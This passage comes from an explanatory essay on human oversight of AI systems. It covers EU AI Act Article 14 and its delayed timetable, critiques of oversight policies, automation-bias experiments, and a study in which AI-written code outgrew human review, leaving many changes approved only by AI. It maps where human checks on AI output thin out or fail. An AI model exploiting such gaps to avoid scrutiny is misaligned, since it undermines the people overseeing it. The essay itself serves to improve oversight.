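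Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. The division matters because the provider writes the warnings and designs the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles and what happens to someone who overrides the system. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) sets a minimum time per case.

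Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police and border control where they consider the rule disproportionate.

The rule also doesn't specify what the two people must look at. If they only compare the faces, a close likeness may fool both of them. One person who checks where the suspect was on the day of the crime would probably be a better safeguard.

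### The new timetable

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it less than a month before that date, because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
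| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |

The exemption for existing systems covers every copy of the same model. In 2030, a private clinic could therefore buy a mammography system that does not meet Article 14, as long as the provider sold the first copy before August 2028 and has not significantly changed the design. If VioGén's simple formula counts as AI under the Act, Spanish police could have until 2030 to comply.

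The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge and do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people often can't do the checking the policies require. The promise of human oversight then makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for errors, because a person was supposed to catch them.

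IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who likewise complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

This criticism applies less to Article 14 than to a law that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also sets requirements for matters such as data and accuracy. Oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. But that leaves overseers to catch the errors the provider could not remove, which may be the hardest to notice. Bainbridge had already described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*.

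The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found evidence for Green's view in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

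Discrimination is also hard to detect one case at a time. Suppose a system rejects 30% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. Of every 40 women it rejects, it would have rejected 30 even if it had treated them like men. A reviewer who looks at one rejected woman will usually find a decision that seems reasonable, but comparing the rejection rates of men and women across 1,000 applicants would probably reveal the gap. This supports Green's proposal to examine the system as a whole rather than rely on the person who handles each case.

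### Why a less accurate reviewer may still be useful

Someone can accept that reviewers are less accurate than the system and still support human oversight, because reviewers contribute more than accuracy. They can have information the system lacks, such as what a caller has just told an Allegheny call worker.

Reviewers can also hear appeals instead of checking every decision. The hypothetical reviewer who corrected 60% of an aid's errors but overturned 5% of its correct answers lowered accuracy below the aid's own 98% by checking everything. Suppose she hears only appeals. Half the people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 3% of those with a right one. For every 1,000 decisions, she would hear about 39 appeals, correct six errors and overturn one or two right decisions. Accuracy would rise to about 98.5%.

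The same reviewer helps on appeal because people who appeal are more likely to have received a wrong decision and may bring new evidence. Angela Lipps's bank records could have cleared her months earlier if somebody had listened to her. But appeals do not help people who never learn that a system judged them. They also correct few errors that favour the person judged, since few people appeal against a decision they like.

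The third reason to keep a reviewer is responsibility. Someone who loses a job or a loan can reasonably expect a person to explain the decision and answer for it, even if that person would make more mistakes than the machine. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if she has the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise she takes the blame for a decision she could barely influence, which is close to what Green fears.

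These replies justify giving people a role, but they don't show that a person can make a faulty system safe. A government could require a human hearing for anyone who contests a decision, and separately require tests of whether routine reviewers catch errors. If the reviewers failed, the hearings would still be worthwhile, but the agency could no longer cite them as proof that the system was safe.

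### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

When people must oversee AI, several measures can help them catch errors. In earlier experiments, these included showing accuracy cues for each case, combining pay with immediate feedback, and asking people to answer before they saw the advice. A warning is cheaper than any of these and is an obvious way for a provider to meet the duty on automation bias.

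Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease from images of tissue by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI advised them on 60 images. It was wrong on ten, always those with the same narrow majority of one colour, such as 60% dark cells and 40% light. Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI.

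In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment also had a group who received the warning but never worked with the AI.

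| What participants read | Errors on images where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar images after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| First experiment: 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
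| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: general warning, no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The evidence for warnings is weaker than it appears from the first few rows. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's error rate over its accuracy, but the difference in effect between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" messages could be due to chance. The "20% wrong" message was reliably better than no information only in the second half of the period with the AI, and not after the AI was turned off. The general warning worked well in the second experiment, both with the AI and afterwards, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on.

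Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped after the AI was turned off in the third experiment, because people without a warning did reliably worse than those who had never used the AI, while people with the warning did not. But a direct comparison of the two groups that had used the AI, at 15% and 24%, was inconclusive.

The last two experiments used the same warning. In a rough average weighted by group size, it reduced errors from about 32% to 24% with the AI and from 26% to 14% afterwards. This suggests a moderate benefit that continued without the AI, but only for minutes, since the whole experiment took about a quarter of an hour. Nobody tested whether people still remembered the warning a week later.

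Most people who copied the errors probably did not believe the AI was infallible. In the third experiment, those who had noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, whether or not they had been warned, when the true rate was 17%. Like Skitka's students, they knew the aid could be wrong but not which cases to doubt. The simulated AI always failed on the same kind of image, so a warning that named that kind would probably have helped more. Article 14's requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations could give providers a reason to issue such specific warnings.

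The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on images that the AI got right, but people could easily judge these images without help. A doctor with a difficult scan might respond to a warning by rejecting good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

### When output doubles

A warning also does not give reviewers more time, and AI can produce work much faster than people can read it. Software companies already have this problem. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections before the programmer merges it.

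*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

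The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. As the company used AI reviewers more, the share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a human other than the author fell from 89% to 68%. Late in the study, the company began to let AI approve some changes by itself.

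The table converts these shares into numbers of changes, scaled so that the company started with 100.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes with human comments grew by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so people did not review less than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. The number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

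A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as those without it. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. A shortage of human attention seems a better explanation for the thinner reviews than excessive trust in AI.

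### Why code is easier to check

Despite this, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. This may be partly because programmers can check code in ways that doctors and military planners can't check their decisions. An automated test runs a program with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Once written, it can run on every change in minutes with almost no human effort. Checking a diagnosis may take a biopsy or years of follow-up, and nobody can test a missile strike beforehand to see whether the target is right.

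Tests therefore reduce the time and effort a check takes (c in the rule for when a check is worth making) and raise the chance that it catches an error (d). A programmer can often undo a faulty change before it does much damage, which lowers the loss (L). So it can make sense to give a minor code change less human review than a prescription.

A test covers only the situations its author thought of, though. If the same AI writes the code and the test, both may reflect the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass. An AI reviewer may also miss a fault that another AI introduced. The reviewers who relied on an outdated record of the school in Minab had a similar problem, because their checks drew on the same source as the error. He and colleagues measured reviews, merges and reversions, so it is unclear how much the company's tests contributed.

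### What reversions miss

A programmer reverses a change only after somebody notices a serious problem and decides that undoing the change is the best solution. The reversion rate therefore misses security holes that nobody has found, code that works today but will be hard to modify next year, and bugs that someone repairs with a new change. If people read less of the code, they may also notice fewer faults, which would keep the reversion rate down even if the faults were still there.

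The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reversions grew to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all changes grew to 1.8 times. Bug fixes grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, so their share of all changes rose by more than 40%.

The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that AI made easier to deal with, or new ones that AI had introduced. To look for new faults, the researchers checked what developers did in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This is mildly reassuring, but the check misses faults that other people fixed or that came to light later. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

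### Deciding what people should read

The pattern is less clear in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the typical gap between these and AI-written changes was about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

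AI can also help reviewers, but it gives them more to check. In a survey of developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review. But when AI had commented on a change they were reviewing, 89% checked whether its comments were valid. The survey found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling so many changes. It also does not show that AI made developers' workload worse, because those with more to review may be more likely to use AI.

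A quarter of the developers used AI to decide which changes to focus on. This may be sensible when they cannot read everything, but they may miss faults in the other changes, as mammogram readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. Companies should also keep track of the code that people no longer read, for example by having people closely review a random sample of the changes that only AI has approved. If they read 200 and find no serious fault, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all the changes approved only by AI have a serious fault that a close reading would reveal. At half an hour each, the 200 reviews would take 100 hours, and reviewers could find faults long before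 anybody had a reason to reverse the change.
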